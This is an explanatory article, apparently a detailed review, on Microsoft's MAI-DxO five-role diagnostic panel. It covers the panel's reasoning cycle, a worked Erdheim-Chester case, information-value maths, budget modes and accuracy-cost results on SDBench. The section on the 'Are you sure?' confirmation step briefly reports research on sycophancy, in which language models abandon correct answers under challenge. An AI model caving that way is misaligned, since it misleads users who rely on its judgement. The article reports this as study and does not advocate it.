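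The baseline prompt does not ask for a list of possible diseases, so a model given only that prompt can go straight from the symptoms to one disease and the tests for it. Writing a list affects what the model does next, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Once "lymphoma" is second on the list, the model is more likely to choose a test that would detect lymphoma or rule it out.

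If language models are poor at building differentials, as Rao's results suggest, Dr. Hypothesis may build a poor one too, since it is the same kind of model with a more specific instruction. Writing the list down lets a human reader spot an omission and gives Dr. Challenger something specific to criticize, but it doesn't add the missing disease. Rao's team studied general-purpose models, not MAI-DxO, so we can learn little from their results about how well the panel corrects this weakness.

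### Whether one model can disagree with itself

The five roles have the same knowledge because one model plays them all. They therefore lack part of the value of a second opinion, which comes from a doctor who has different knowledge and makes different mistakes. If the model has never learned about a rare disease, Dr. Hypothesis will not list it and Dr. Challenger will not point out that it is missing. If the model wrongly believes that a certain test is reliable, every role will treat it as reliable.

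Suppose five doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right in about 84% of cases. If all five always make the same mistakes, it will be right in 70%, the same as one doctor alone.

A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose that in 20% of cases none of the five knows the disease, and that in the remaining 80% each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each doctor is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 79% of the time. More doctors of the same kind could never raise that above 80%. MAI-DxO's roles don't vote, so these figures are not estimates of its accuracy, but they show why the panel's agreement should not count as five separate opinions.

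The ensemble comes closer to this calculation because it repeats the whole diagnosis. Its runs can differ by chance in the questions they ask and the diseases they consider, so a slip in one run may not occur in the next. Choosing among the runs can correct such slips, but not a gap that is present in every run.

Still, role-play could plausibly help a model use knowledge it already has. Plain GPT-5 missed the scurvy, while the panel running on GPT-5 found it. Both used the same weights, so the plain run had the necessary knowledge available but didn't use it. An instruction to look for findings that the favored diagnosis doesn't explain is a reasonable way to bring out such knowledge. But one pair of runs is thin evidence, because a model's answers vary from run to run and plain GPT-5 might have diagnosed scurvy on a second attempt.

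The developers' review of cases doesn't show how large the shared blind spots are, because they looked at cases where the panel and plain o3 disagreed. Shared blind spots would appear in cases where the two agreed on a wrong answer, and the preprint does not report a review of those. Its chart of how each version of the panel scored on each of the 56 newest cases can show where every version failed, but not whether they all named the same wrong disease.

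Researchers could take the cases that the plain model gets wrong and count how often the panel gives the same wrong diagnosis. They could also give Dr. Challenger's role to another company's model, keep everything else the same, and see whether accuracy rises. The preprint reports neither experiment, though the second should be fairly easy because MAI-DxO works with many underlying models. Even a mixed panel would not be fully independent, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

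### Whether the role prompts are public

Running these experiments on Microsoft's own panel would require the instructions for the five doctors. The preprint describes each role in only one sentence, and the web page for Nori and colleagues' 2026 code release has no link to the full role prompts.

The short descriptions leave things out. When Dr. Stewardship approved the woman's biopsy, it justified the expense with a "tissue-proof rule" that the preprint never explains. The name suggests an instruction to get a tissue sample before committing to certain diagnoses. If so, part of the panel's success may come from specific medical advice in the prompts, which the team's physician advisers helped write, rather than from the division into five roles. The same advice might also help a plain model.

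Outside developers have tried to rebuild the system from the preprint. The Swarm Corporation made one open-source version, *Open-MAI-Dx-Orchestrator* (2025), with its own software for running agents. Such versions lack Microsoft's role prompts, so they can test the general idea of a five-doctor panel, but their scores would not show how well Microsoft's own panel works.

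## One round of the panel, from discussion to action

Microsoft has not published the five doctors' full instructions, but Nori and colleagues do describe the cycle in which the doctors work. The preprint's transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case follows that cycle from the first question to the diagnosis. In the 2025 version, a round runs like this:

1. The underlying model reads the case so far, including the Gatekeeper's latest replies.
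2. It plays the five doctors in a structured discussion, which Nori and colleagues call the "Chain of Debate".
3. The panel agrees on one of three actions: to ask questions, to order tests or to commit to a diagnosis.
4. The orchestrator sends the questions or test orders to the Gatekeeper. In one version of the system, the panel sees the estimated price of the tests first and can cancel them.
5. The Gatekeeper replies, and the next round starts with the new findings.

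If the panel chooses to diagnose, the orchestrator asks whether it is sure, and the panel can still go back to asking questions and ordering tests. 字母榜 describes the same cycle in the *Science* version, where the doctors discuss the case, choose among the same three actions, and discuss it again when test results come back.

MAI-DxO's instructions allow up to five questions or three tests in a round. Plain o3, run with the baseline prompt, had no such limit. The baseline prompt forbids mixing questions and tests in one turn. The panel probably follows the same rule, since it never mixes them in the transcript. Nori and colleagues mention no maximum number of rounds.

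Small batches give the panel more chances to revise its plan. When it orders three tests together, it bases all three on the same ranking of diseases, so the first result cannot influence the choice of the second. In a batch of ten, several tests might be for diseases that the first result would have made unlikely.

### How the panel decides to stop

The undisclosed certainty threshold for a diagnosis could work in at least two ways. The model might write a probability, which software then compares with a fixed number. Or the instructions might tell the model to diagnose once it is, say, 90% sure, and leave it to judge when that is. In the transcript, the panel proposes its diagnosis without giving a probability or any reasoning. That fits the second option slightly better, but the transcript may leave out a probability the model wrote.

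The figure balances the risk of diagnosing too early against the risk of ordering too many tests. In the invented calculation, the probability of Erdheim-Chester disease rose to 49% after the woman's normal IgG4 result. A threshold of 45% would have ended her case there, before the biopsy, while a threshold of 99.9% might have kept the panel ordering tests after it.

A single confidence threshold cannot apply to every version of the panel, because some versions eventually had to answer however unsure they were. Nori and colleagues also tested one such version that had to diagnose from the opening sentences alone, and another that could ask questions but not order tests.

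"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" doesn't explain how the panel settles disagreements. It says the panel "reaches consensus" on an action but mentions no vote, chair or fixed number of turns. Dr. Stewardship can veto an expensive test, but there is no published rule for what happens if Dr. Test-Chooser insists on it. Because one model writes all five parts, "consensus" may mean little more than that the model's text ends with a single action.

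The transcript doesn't help answer this because it contains no real dispute. It includes two notes from the panel's discussions. In both, Dr. Challenger raises an alternative without opposing the proposed tests, and Dr. Stewardship then approves the order. Reuters describes the panel as experts "collaborating", which fits these notes better than "debate".

### Asking the panel whether it is sure

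When the panel proposes a diagnosis, the orchestrator replies with a message that begins "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The message instructs the panel to consider other possible diseases, follow-up questions, specialized tests, and anything else that could confirm or rule out its answer. The panel should favor questions and cheaper or less invasive tests where possible, but it may order expensive ones, and it should not repeat a test. If the panel has doubts, it can ask for more information. Otherwise it repeats its diagnosis, which then goes to the Judge.

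SDBench accepts only one final diagnosis per case, so a message that appeared only after wrong answers would in effect give MAI-DxO a second attempt. The transcript suggests that this doesn't happen, because the woman's panel received the message after a correct diagnosis, and it contains nothing about her or her disease. The message may belong to a stage King and Nori describe, in which the system checks its own reasoning before deciding whether to proceed.

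Research on how language models react to such questions gives mixed support for the idea. One risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user even when the user is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in conversation, challenges containing no new information led models to abandon correct answers and did not lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, found that even such a challenge could help a model correct itself if the model had room to reason before it replied.

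Neither paper tested MAI-DxO. Its confirmation message, unlike a bare "Are you sure?", gives the panel the option to collect more evidence, so a doubtful panel can order a test instead of switching to another disease. The main 2025 results also came from o3, which reasons before it answers.

Even so, the step can lower accuracy if the panel is usually right already. Suppose the panel has the correct diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases when the message arrives, and the message makes it abandon 5% of those, or four cases. To break even, it would have to correct four of the 20 wrong diagnoses, or 20%. If the panel started with 90 correct diagnoses, the same 5% would be 4.5 cases, and it would have to correct 45% of the 10 wrong ones. The step therefore becomes harder to justify as the underlying model improves, unless better models are also less likely to abandon correct answers.

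Nori and colleagues do not report how often the panel changed its diagnosis at this point, and they did not test the panel without this step. The baseline prompt contains no similar question. Some of MAI-DxO's advantage over the baseline could therefore come from rechecking the answer, which a plain model could also do, rather than from the five roles.

### The first three rounds of the woman's case

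Wood, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) described the real patient behind the transcript in *Case 18-2025*. MAI-DxO's simulated consultation with her took 14 messages: the opening, five rounds of requests and replies, and a final exchange about the diagnosis.

According to the opening, the thickened soft tissue was around her heart and blood vessels, in the mediastinum (the space between the lungs), and in the retroperitoneum (the space at the back of the abdomen, where the kidneys lie).

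The panel used its first round to ask broad questions about her symptoms, how they had developed, her medicines and any past procedures. She had been short of breath for two months, and her legs and abdomen had swollen. She had also been very thirsty and was passing a lot of urine. Eight days earlier, she had started taking desmopressin, which replaces a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water.

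In the second round, the panel asked about dry eyes, swollen salivary glands, joint pain, rashes and fingers that change color in the cold. These are typical signs of autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The patient denied most of them but mentioned she had rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints, and that her son had lupus, another autoimmune disease. The panel asked no more about the arthritis.

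In the third round, the panel returned to desmopressin and asked whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes insipidus. It learned that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, in which the brain releases too little of the hormone that helps the body retain water. Despite its name, the condition has nothing to do with blood sugar. The panel had needed an extra round to turn desmopressin, one of six medicines on a list, into a major clue.

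The other questions in that round covered her recent scans, her liver and kidneys, symptoms of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas), and lumps around the eyes and salivary glands. The scans showed soft tissue around both kidneys and the aorta, the body's main artery, as well as a bulky pancreas and a thickened sac around the heart.

The transcript doesn't include the panel's discussion from these three rounds, so readers can't tell which role suggested which question. The choice of organs in the third round suggests that the panel was already considering IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes inflammation and scarring in many parts of the body.

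### From the first ranking to the biopsy

Before the fourth round, the panel reasonably ranked IgG4-related disease ahead of Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma. According to MSD Manuals' *IgG4-Related Disease*, the condition may account for most otherwise unexplained cases of scarring in the retroperitoneum, and the scar tissue usually surrounds the aorta. The disease can also inflame the pancreas, which would explain why the woman's was bulky.

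Erdheim-Chester disease is far rarer. *When flames hit the brain, and the spark is far away* puts the number of cases in the medical literature at about 1,500, with three men affected for every woman. But the disease also produces tissue around the kidneys and aorta that is so characteristic that doctors have named the two signs "hairy kidney" and "coated aorta". These signs and the diabetes insipidus were good reasons to rank such a rare disease second.

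In the fourth round, the two blood tests for inflammation came back high, which helped little because all three diseases can cause inflammation. The normal IgG4 level moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of the list.

The panel could have diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease at this point but ordered more tests instead, so its certainty was presumably still below the threshold. After the next set of results, it diagnosed the disease immediately. The threshold must therefore lie between those two levels of certainty, but without probabilities the range can't be quantified.

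In the fifth round, the panel ordered a biopsy with five immunohistochemical stains, which attach to particular proteins and show which kinds of cells are present. The panel was looking for foamy histiocytes, cells that look foamy because they store fat. In Erdheim-Chester disease, these cells carry the protein CD68 but not CD1a.

One of the five stains tested the tissue for IgG4, which gave the panel a second check on its former leading diagnosis. None specifically targeted lymphoma, although it was second on the list and Dr. Challenger had warned that signs of it in the biopsy would change the leading diagnosis. In a hospital, a pathologist who saw suspicious cells would add stains for lymphoma.

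Along with the leg X-rays, Dr. Test-Chooser requested a test on the biopsy tissue for V600E, a mutation in the BRAF gene. BRAF produces a protein that passes on signals for cells to grow, and the mutation keeps the protein switched on.

These orders closely follow specialist advice. Goyal, Heaney and colleagues (2020), in *Erdheim-Chester disease*, strongly recommend a biopsy even when scans are highly suggestive, to confirm the disease and look for mutations. They call hardening of the bones in both legs a defining feature, and more than 90% of patients have bone lesions. Their advice also helps explain why Dr. Stewardship, whose task is to limit costs, approved an invasive test, citing a "tissue-proof rule".

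A positive BRAF test is more useful than a negative one. *When flames hit the brain, and the spark is far away* reports the V600E mutation in about half of patients with Erdheim-Chester disease, and *Erdheim-Chester Disease Presenting as a Suprasellar Mass* reports it in around 65%. A negative result would therefore have left the disease quite possible. A positive result also affects treatment, because the drug vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein.

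All three results supported Erdheim-Chester disease. The panel proposed that diagnosis, received the confirmation message and repeated its answer without asking for anything more. Its diagnosis matched the published one.

A hospital team would have had more to do after the diagnosis. Goyal and colleagues recommend a full-body PET-CT scan and MRI scans of the brain and heart for newly diagnosed patients, to find out how far the disease has spread. SDBench ends at the diagnosis, so the panel did not need those scans, and its total cost does not include them.

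### Which of the decisive findings were real

The transcript gives these labels to the findings that mattered most.

| Round | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great thirst and heavy urination | Real |
| 1 | Recent start of desmopressin | Synthetic |
| 3 | Confirmed central diabetes insipidus | Synthetic |
| 3 | Soft tissue around the kidneys and aorta | Real |
| 4 | Normal IgG4 level | Synthetic |
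| 5 | Foamy histiocytes with CD68 but not CD1a | Synthetic |
| 5 | Hardened bone in both legs | Synthetic |
| 5 | BRAF mutation in the histiocytes | Real |

The panel's leading diagnosis changed because of a synthetic result, the normal IgG4 level, but the final diagnosis had firmer support. In the earlier calculation, which used invented probabilities, Erdheim-Chester disease had a 49% probability after the IgG4 test, and the other two diseases shared the remaining 51%. If 50% of patients with Erdheim-Chester disease have the BRAF mutation, and 1% of patients with either of the others do, the positive BRAF result alone would raise the probability of Erdheim-Chester disease to (0.49 × 0.50) / (0.49 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.01), or about 98%. On these assumptions, the panel could have chosen correctly among its three diseases without the synthetic biopsy or X-rays.

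The mutation is much less helpful in ruling out Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a related disease that was not on the panel's list. V600E usually occurs in 50% to 60% of cases of either disease, according to Goyal and colleagues. The CD1a stain distinguishes them because Langerhans cells carry that protein, but the CD1a result was synthetic. The real scans still favored Erdheim-Chester disease, because tissue around the kidneys and aorta is much more typical of it.

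In the transcript, the panel's test orders appear in the same message as its note, which names the biopsy and X-ray findings that would support Erdheim-Chester disease. Nori and colleagues do not explain whether the orchestrator removes the note before sending the orders to the Gatekeeper. If it doesn't, the Gatekeeper could read what the panel expected to find before inventing the results.

### One request at a time

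The limits of five questions and three tests are a compromise between ordering everything at once and waiting for each reply. Nori and colleagues compared their usual batched version with one that made a single request per turn, using o3 on the 56 hidden cases. Both versions correctly diagnosed 47 of the 56 cases (83.9%). The average estimated cost was $5,084 with batches and $3,991 with single requests, about a fifth less.

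The preprint does not break down the saving, but most of it probably came from skipping tests that earlier results made unnecessary. Grouping questions differently would not save money by itself, because SDBench charges $300 for any unbroken run of questions. Making requests one at a time could even add visits if the panel alternated between questions and tests.

Ordering the tests one at a time might have saved little in the woman's case. After the normal IgG4 result, the panel could have skipped the inflammation tests, but these are cheap. It could also have waited for the biopsy result before ordering the BRAF test, which would have been wasted if the tissue had shown lymphoma. The panel would still have needed the biopsy, which specialists recommend whatever the X-rays show.

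Nori and colleagues kept the batches because clinicians who reviewed the setup considered them more realistic. Hospitals usually run several blood tests on one sample, which spares the patient repeated needles and suits how laboratories work. Batching also shortens the wait for results. The woman's panel made 21 requests in five rounds, which would have taken 21 rounds one at a time. SDBench doesn't include delays in its costs, so the lower cost of single requests doesn't reflect their main disadvantage.

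Both versions answered 47 of 56 cases correctly, which gives each a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 91%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The two versions may also have failed on different cases.

The human doctors in the 2025 study made their requests one at a time because that made the test interface easier to use. They could therefore respond to each result before choosing the next test, while the panel in the main results chose up to three tests before seeing any of their results.

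## Weighing what a test reveals against what it costs

Making one request at a time saved the panel money, probably because early results made some later tests unnecessary. To recognize an unnecessary test, a doctor has to estimate what its result would add. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the person making it sees the evidence first. A test is worth ordering when that improvement outweighs its price, risk and delay.

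Language models often order tests too freely. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. MAI-DxO is designed to limit this through the instructions for its five roles and, in some versions, a tracker that shows the panel what its tests will cost.

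### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in units called bits. If the possible diseases have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + …)

With two possible diseases, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain from a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

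Expected gain = H(now) − [P(positive) × H(after a positive) + P(negative) × H(after a negative)]

In an invented example, a patient has either lymphoma (70% likely) or tuberculosis (30%), both of which can cause fever, weight loss and swollen lymph nodes. The entropy of the diagnosis is 0.881 bits. A $50 test is positive in 90% of patients with lymphoma and 10% of those with tuberculosis. A $2,000 test is positive in 95% of patients with lymphoma and 5% of those with tuberculosis.

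| | $50 test | $2,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 66% | 68% |
| Probability of lymphoma after a positive | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Probability of lymphoma after a negative | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| Average entropy after the result | 0.425 bits | 0.263 bits |
| Expected gain | 0.456 bits | 0.618 bits |

The expensive test provides more information, about 0.62 bits compared with 0.46 for the cheap one. But the cheap test provides about 30 times as much information per dollar, and the doctor can still order the expensive one afterwards.

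The next table compares five strategies, each ending with the doctor choosing the more probable disease. The figures assume that an error in one test does not make an error in the other more likely.

| Strategy | Average cost | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | 70% |
| $50 test only | $50 | 90% |
| $50 test, then the $2,000 test if the first is negative | $730 | 95.3% |
| $2,000 test only | $2,000 | 95% |
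| Both tests for everyone | $2,050 | 95.3% |

The practical argument for sequential diagnosis is that starting with the cheap test and ordering the expensive one only after a negative result costs about a third as much as going straight to the expensive test, and is slightly more accurate.

### When a result would not change the decision

Giving both tests to everyone adds $1,320 to the average bill without producing any more correct diagnoses. After a positive result on the $50 test, the probability of lymphoma is 95.5%. If the $2,000 test then came back negative, lymphoma would still be the more likely diagnosis, at 52.5%. The second test therefore cannot change the diagnosis, even though its expected information gain is about 0.15 bits.

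Entropy is therefore only a proxy for the value of information, which depends on what the doctor will do with the result. The second test is worthless to a doctor who only has to name the more likely disease, but the difference between 95.5% and 52.5% could be very important to one about to start chemotherapy.

If every wrong diagnosis is equally bad, a simple version of the calculation is

Net value = V × (expected chance of being right after the test − chance of being right now) − cost of the test

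where V is what a correct diagnosis is worth in dollars. Suppose V is $10,000. The $50 test raises the chance of being right from 70% to 90%, which is worth $2,000, so the doctor should order it. If it comes back negative, tuberculosis leads with 79.4%, and the $2,000 test would raise the chance of being right to 95%. That improvement is worth about $1,560, less than the test costs, so the doctor should stop. With V at $20,000, it is worth about $3,120 and the doctor should go on.

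This calculation also gives a stopping rule, which is to diagnose once no remaining test is worth more than it costs. MAI-DxO instead stops when its certainty reaches an undisclosed threshold. A fixed threshold is simpler, but it doesn't account for the cost of the next test or whether any available test could help.

Looking only one test ahead can also mislead. In the case of the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, the biopsy supplied the tissue for the BRAF test, so judging it only by what the microscope would show would have undervalued it.

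### Programs that did the calculation

The early diagnostic programs that Nori and colleagues trace to Gorry and Barnett in 1968 built this kind of reasoning into their calculations. Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion reviewed decision theory in such programs in 1988. Horvitz also worked with David Heckerman, Bharat Nathwani and others on Pathfinder, a program for pathologists that they described in 1984 and in later papers. These researchers called their models normative, meaning that they set out how a rational person should decide, whether or not doctors reason that way.

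A program of this kind needs a list of diseases with a starting probability for each, a table of how often each finding occurs in each disease, and a value for how good or bad each outcome would be. For each available test, it can then work through the possible results, update the probabilities, find the best decision in each case, and average the values of the outcomes. It subtracts the cost of each test from that average and recommends the test with the highest remaining value.

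Filling in the table was harder than doing the arithmetic. A hypothetical program with 50 diseases and 100 yes-or-no findings needs 5,000 probabilities, even if it treats the findings as unrelated within each disease. But findings often go together, as the woman's two raised inflammation tests did. The 100 findings form 4,950 pairs, so allowing for every pair in every disease would take another 247,500 numbers. Specialists had to supply figures like these, and someone had to revise them when medicine changed, which helps explain why the programs never spread.

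A language model uses what it has learned from text instead of a table of probabilities. It can suggest that a normal IgG4 level counts against IgG4-related disease even though nobody entered a probability for that pair. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases and tests, so it can bring up hand sanitizer in a case that seems to be about alcohol withdrawal. A hand-built program could consider hand sanitizer only if its programmers had included it.

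MAI-DxO's instructions tell the panel to choose tests that best separate the leading diagnoses and to prefer cheaper tests when they are equally informative. The panel therefore reasons about the value of information in words, which does not automatically replace calculating it. Nori and colleagues do not report that MAI-DxO computes entropy, expected gain or net value.

In its publicity, as reported by 박, Microsoft says the system precisely quantifies the expected value and cost of tests to find the best route to a diagnosis. The budget tracker does quantify cost, but the preprint describes no calculation of expected value, only the roles' instructions. 字母榜's account of the *Science* version doesn't mention a calculation either.

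Verbal reasoning may be good enough in many cases, since a doctor can see without calculating that a $50 blood test should come before a $2,000 scan. It is less dependable when the choice is close, such as when a moderately useful test costs moderately more. A developer could combine the two approaches by having the language model output its probabilities and ordinary software calculate which test is worth most. The estimates might still be wrong, but outsiders could compare them with published studies.

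### A question about hand sanitizer

The hand-sanitizer case from the 2025 preprint shows how much the right question can save. On its own, o3 investigated antibiotic poisoning and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795, including at least $300 for the visit. The confirmatory test found raised acetone, which fits the patient's confession because the body turns isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of some hand sanitizers, into acetone.

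A yes to the panel's question is much stronger evidence than a no, because few patients would falsely claim to have drunk hand sanitizer, but some who drank it would deny it. Suppose the panel initially puts the probability of hand-sanitizer poisoning at 10%, half the patients who drank it would admit it, and 1% of the others would say yes by mistake. A yes would raise the probability to about 85%, while a no would lower it only to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the panel was right to follow the confession with a blood test and would have been wrong to drop the idea after a denial.

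The case also shows that the value of a question depends on the list of possible diagnoses. A question about hand sanitizer seems pointless to a doctor who is considering only antibiotics and brain disease. The saving began when Dr. Hypothesis added a poison to the list, before anyone compared prices. Nori and colleagues wrote that plain o3 "seemed to lack a theory of information value" and ordered tests that were merely reasonable for its current list, though in this case the list itself may have been the bigger problem.

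SDBench makes questions look especially attractive, because extra ones are free within a visit and the simulated patient does not hide embarrassing facts.

### The budget tracker

The optional budget tracker gives the panel price estimates before it commits to an order. In the 2025 version, it works like this:

1. The panel drafts an order for one or more tests.
2. A separate call to a language model estimates the price of each test and adds up what the case has cost so far.
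3. The panel compares these figures with a maximum budget and can cancel any of the tests.
4. The remaining orders go to the Gatekeeper.

According to 字母榜, the *Science* version also estimates the cost of tests before ordering them, checks the running total and can cancel some of the tests.

The tracker can show the panel that a scan would use up half the remaining money, but it doesn't assess how useful the scan would be. The five roles still have to judge whether it is worth the money. A tight budget could therefore make a good panel more selective, but it could also reduce a poor panel's spending without improving its choice of tests.

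The tracker's estimates may also differ from the final bill, which SDBench calculates by converting each order into billing codes and looking up their prices. Nori and colleagues describe the tracker only as a language model call and do not report how closely its estimates match the final prices. If it overestimated the price of a biopsy, the panel might cancel a test it could have afforded.

### Five ways to run the panel

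The 2025 preprint describes five modes, which switch parts of the same system on or off.

**Instant answer** tests how well the panel can diagnose a case from only its opening two or three sentences, without asking questions or ordering tests.

**Questions only** lets the panel question the patient but not order tests. SDBench charges for one visit, so every case costs $300.

**Budgeted** adds the tracker and a maximum budget. Developers can set the maximum at different levels, so this mode covers a range of results.

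The **No budget** mode is the standard panel. Dr. Stewardship still argues for cheaper tests, but the panel has no spending tracker or limit. The hand-sanitizer comparison used this mode, so the savings it showed did not depend on a budget.

**Ensemble** runs several no-budget panels on the same case, independently of one another. A further panel then chooses the best of their diagnoses.

The researchers compare the modes by plotting accuracy against average estimated cost. An option is on the accuracy-cost frontier, also called a Pareto frontier, if no alternative beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. In the lymphoma example, the $2,000 test alone is not on the frontier, because starting with the $50 test is both cheaper and more accurate. The $50 test alone is on it, because every more accurate strategy costs more. Choosing between two points on the frontier requires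 a separate judgment about how much the added accuracy is worth.

Antipov gives three results for MAI-DxO running on GPT-5, from the *Science* paper's 304 journal cases.

| Setting, GPT-5, 2026 | Correct diagnoses | Average estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted, tighter | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| Budgeted, looser | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| No budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |

Compared with no budget, the tighter budget cut the average bill by about three quarters and lowered diagnostic accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, or 11 of the 304 cases. Moving from the tighter to the looser budget cost $938 more per case and led to four more correct diagnoses, or about $71,000 for each additional one. Removing the budget cost another $3,190 per case and led to seven more, at about $139,000 each.

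These prices per diagnosis are very rough. A difference of four cases in 304 could easily be due to chance, and each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of more than four points. The cost difference is much larger, so it is safer to conclude that a budget saves a lot of money in this simulation and probably reduces accuracy a little.

The results also suggest that the no-budget panel spends much of its money on tests that do not change its answer. Some of these tests may be wasteful, but others may confirm a correct diagnosis, which earns no extra credit on SDBench. The woman's panel had already ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first when it ordered her biopsy. Stopping there would have earned the same score at a lower cost, but her real doctors would still have needed the biopsy. A budgeted panel could therefore look efficient partly because it skips tests that a hospital would have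 to do later.

Accuracy and savings figures should come from the same version of MAI-DxO. 박 reports both the 83% accuracy and a large reduction in estimated costs without saying which version produced the savings. The panel that reached 83.2% spent more than the $4,725 average for doctors who could look things up. The budgeted versions spent less than half as much as those doctors but were slightly less accurate than the no-budget panel. Antipov therefore concludes that the results do not support the claim that AI always chooses the cheaper route.

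### What the ensemble bought in 2025

The 2025 results for o3 follow a similar pattern on the 304 journal cases. A budgeted version scored 79.9% at an average cost of $2,396 per case, and the no-budget panel scored 81.9% at $4,735. The ensemble reached 85.5%, the highest accuracy in the preprint, at $7,184. It diagnosed about 11 more cases correctly than the single no-budget panel and cost $2,449 more per case, or roughly $68,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

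Nori and colleagues add up the tests from all the panels but charge for duplicates only once. The preprint does not give the number of panels, but their overlap can be estimated from the bill. Two panels spending $4,735 each would have cost $9,470 in total, and about a quarter of that would have been duplication. With three panels, the share would have been about half. The panels therefore ordered many of the same expensive tests, as might be expected when one model plays every doctor.

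The ensemble can help in two ways. Running several panels makes it more likely that at least one finds the right disease, although the final panel still has to recognize it among the wrong ones. The panels together also order more tests than any single panel does. The preprint does not separate these effects or say whether the final panel receives all the test results or only the proposed diagnoses.

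If two panels order the same blood test and the article has no result for it, the Gatekeeper could give each panel a different synthetic finding. A real laboratory would run the test once and report one number, which might mislead every panel in the same way. If the synthetic results do vary, the ensemble gets several chances at a helpful result but is charged for only one test.

For a real patient, the ensemble would also mean more procedures. A hospital could cheaply run ten panels overnight, but the patient would have to undergo every different test any of them ordered. It would make more sense for the panels to pool their results after each round and agree on the next test, which might keep some of the benefit of several opinions with fewer extra tests. But the panels would then be less independent, because a misleading early result would influence them all.

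### What a price leaves out

A test's estimated cost only loosely reflects its other burdens. An MRI scan is expensive but painless, and it uses no X-rays. A CT scan is often cheaper but exposes the patient to radiation. Taking blood from an artery costs far less than either scan and hurts more. A tuberculosis culture is inexpensive but can take weeks.

The preprint lists factors besides cost that a practical system would have to consider: risk, discomfort, waiting times, delays during acute illness, whether a test is available where the patient is, and whether an insurer will authorize it. A system that minimized only cost could make poor choices on all of these.

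One way to include such burdens is to convert them to dollars and add them to the price. Suppose the $50 test in the lymphoma example takes a week, the $2,000 test gives a result the same day, and each day without treatment does harm equivalent to $500. The $50 test then has a full cost of $3,550 and is the worse first choice. If a $1,500 biopsy carries a 1% risk of a bleed that is as bad as losing $50,000, the risk adds $500. The hard part is agreeing on the dollar figures, since a frightened patient, a surgeon and an insurer may value the same risk very differently.

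The older decision-theoretic systems included such judgments because their designers had to state how bad each outcome would be. Horvitz and Adam Seiver's 1997 work on trauma care dealt with time-critical action. In trauma, even a cheap, accurate test can be the wrong choice if the patient may bleed to death before the result arrives. The training of MAI-DxO's underlying model presumably covered this risk, and the panel's roles could raise it in discussion, but doing so would not improve MAI-DxO's score because SDBench does not penalize delay.

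SDBench simplifies benefits as much as costs, giving the same credit for every correct diagnosis, whether the disease is curable, untreatable or likely to clear up without treatment. Diagnosing scurvy helps the patient a great deal because vitamin C cures it. An expensive test that distinguishes between two untreatable diseases may help much less.

The benchmark also leaves out the cost of false alarms. All the patients in the 304 journal cases were ill, so the researchers could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In ordinary practice, a scan can reveal a harmless lump that leads to more scans and perhaps a biopsy. The expected cost of the first scan includes this follow-up, which matters more when most patients have nothing serious.

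Researchers could measure some of these burdens without changing the panel, because the transcripts already record every test order. They could count needle biopsies, estimate radiation doses and add up typical waiting times, then report these next to the dollar total. Nori and colleagues score cases in the 2026 public release on accuracy and the cost of tests, as they did in 2025. With the added measures, a hospital could see whether a cheaper setting also spares patients pain and delay, or mainly replaces expensive scans with cheaper tests that hurt more or take longer.

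## What the panel adds to the language model underneath

According to 字母榜's account of the *Science* paper, GPT-5 alone correctly diagnosed 240 of the 304 journal cases (78.9%), at an average estimated cost of $8,409. With the no-budget panel, the same model correctly diagnosed 253 (83.2%) at about $5,430, or 35% less.

The panel accounts for a small share of MAI-DxO's lead over human doctors. MAI-DxO beat doctors who could look things up by 47.1 percentage points, and plain GPT-5 beat them by 42.8, about nine tenths as much. IT之家 also interprets the study's data to mean that most of the improvement comes from the stronger underlying model and that the orchestrator adds to it.

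The panel's effect on cost is much larger. With the tighter of its two reported budgets, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed two more cases than GPT-5 alone, at about 15% of the cost. In this simulation, a hospital satisfied with GPT-5's accuracy could match it without most of the tests.

But the 2025 baseline prompt for the plain model never mentions cost. It tells the model to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis," and its sample order lists a blood count and a chest X-ray, with room for more. Some of the panel's savings may therefore come from being told to economize, an instruction that could be added to the plain model's prompt in one sentence.

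Antipov reports that MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on the 325 emergency cases. That figure measures the panel and GPT-5 together, so isolating the panel's contribution would require GPT-5's own score on the same cases.

### Whether 13 cases could be luck

The panel could have made its net gain of 13 cases by correcting 18 of GPT-5's wrong answers and replacing five right ones with wrong ones, or by correcting 43 and replacing 30. Both give 253 correct diagnoses, but the first pattern is much harder to attribute to chance.

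Nori and colleagues used a paired permutation test for the 2025 results. In each of 10,000 rounds, they randomly swapped the panel's and the baseline's marks within each case, then counted how often the shuffled gain was at least as large as the real one. Swapping changes nothing when both got a case right or both got it wrong, so the result depends only on the cases where they differed.

The table applies the same reasoning to the two invented patterns for GPT-5. The range in the last column is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain.

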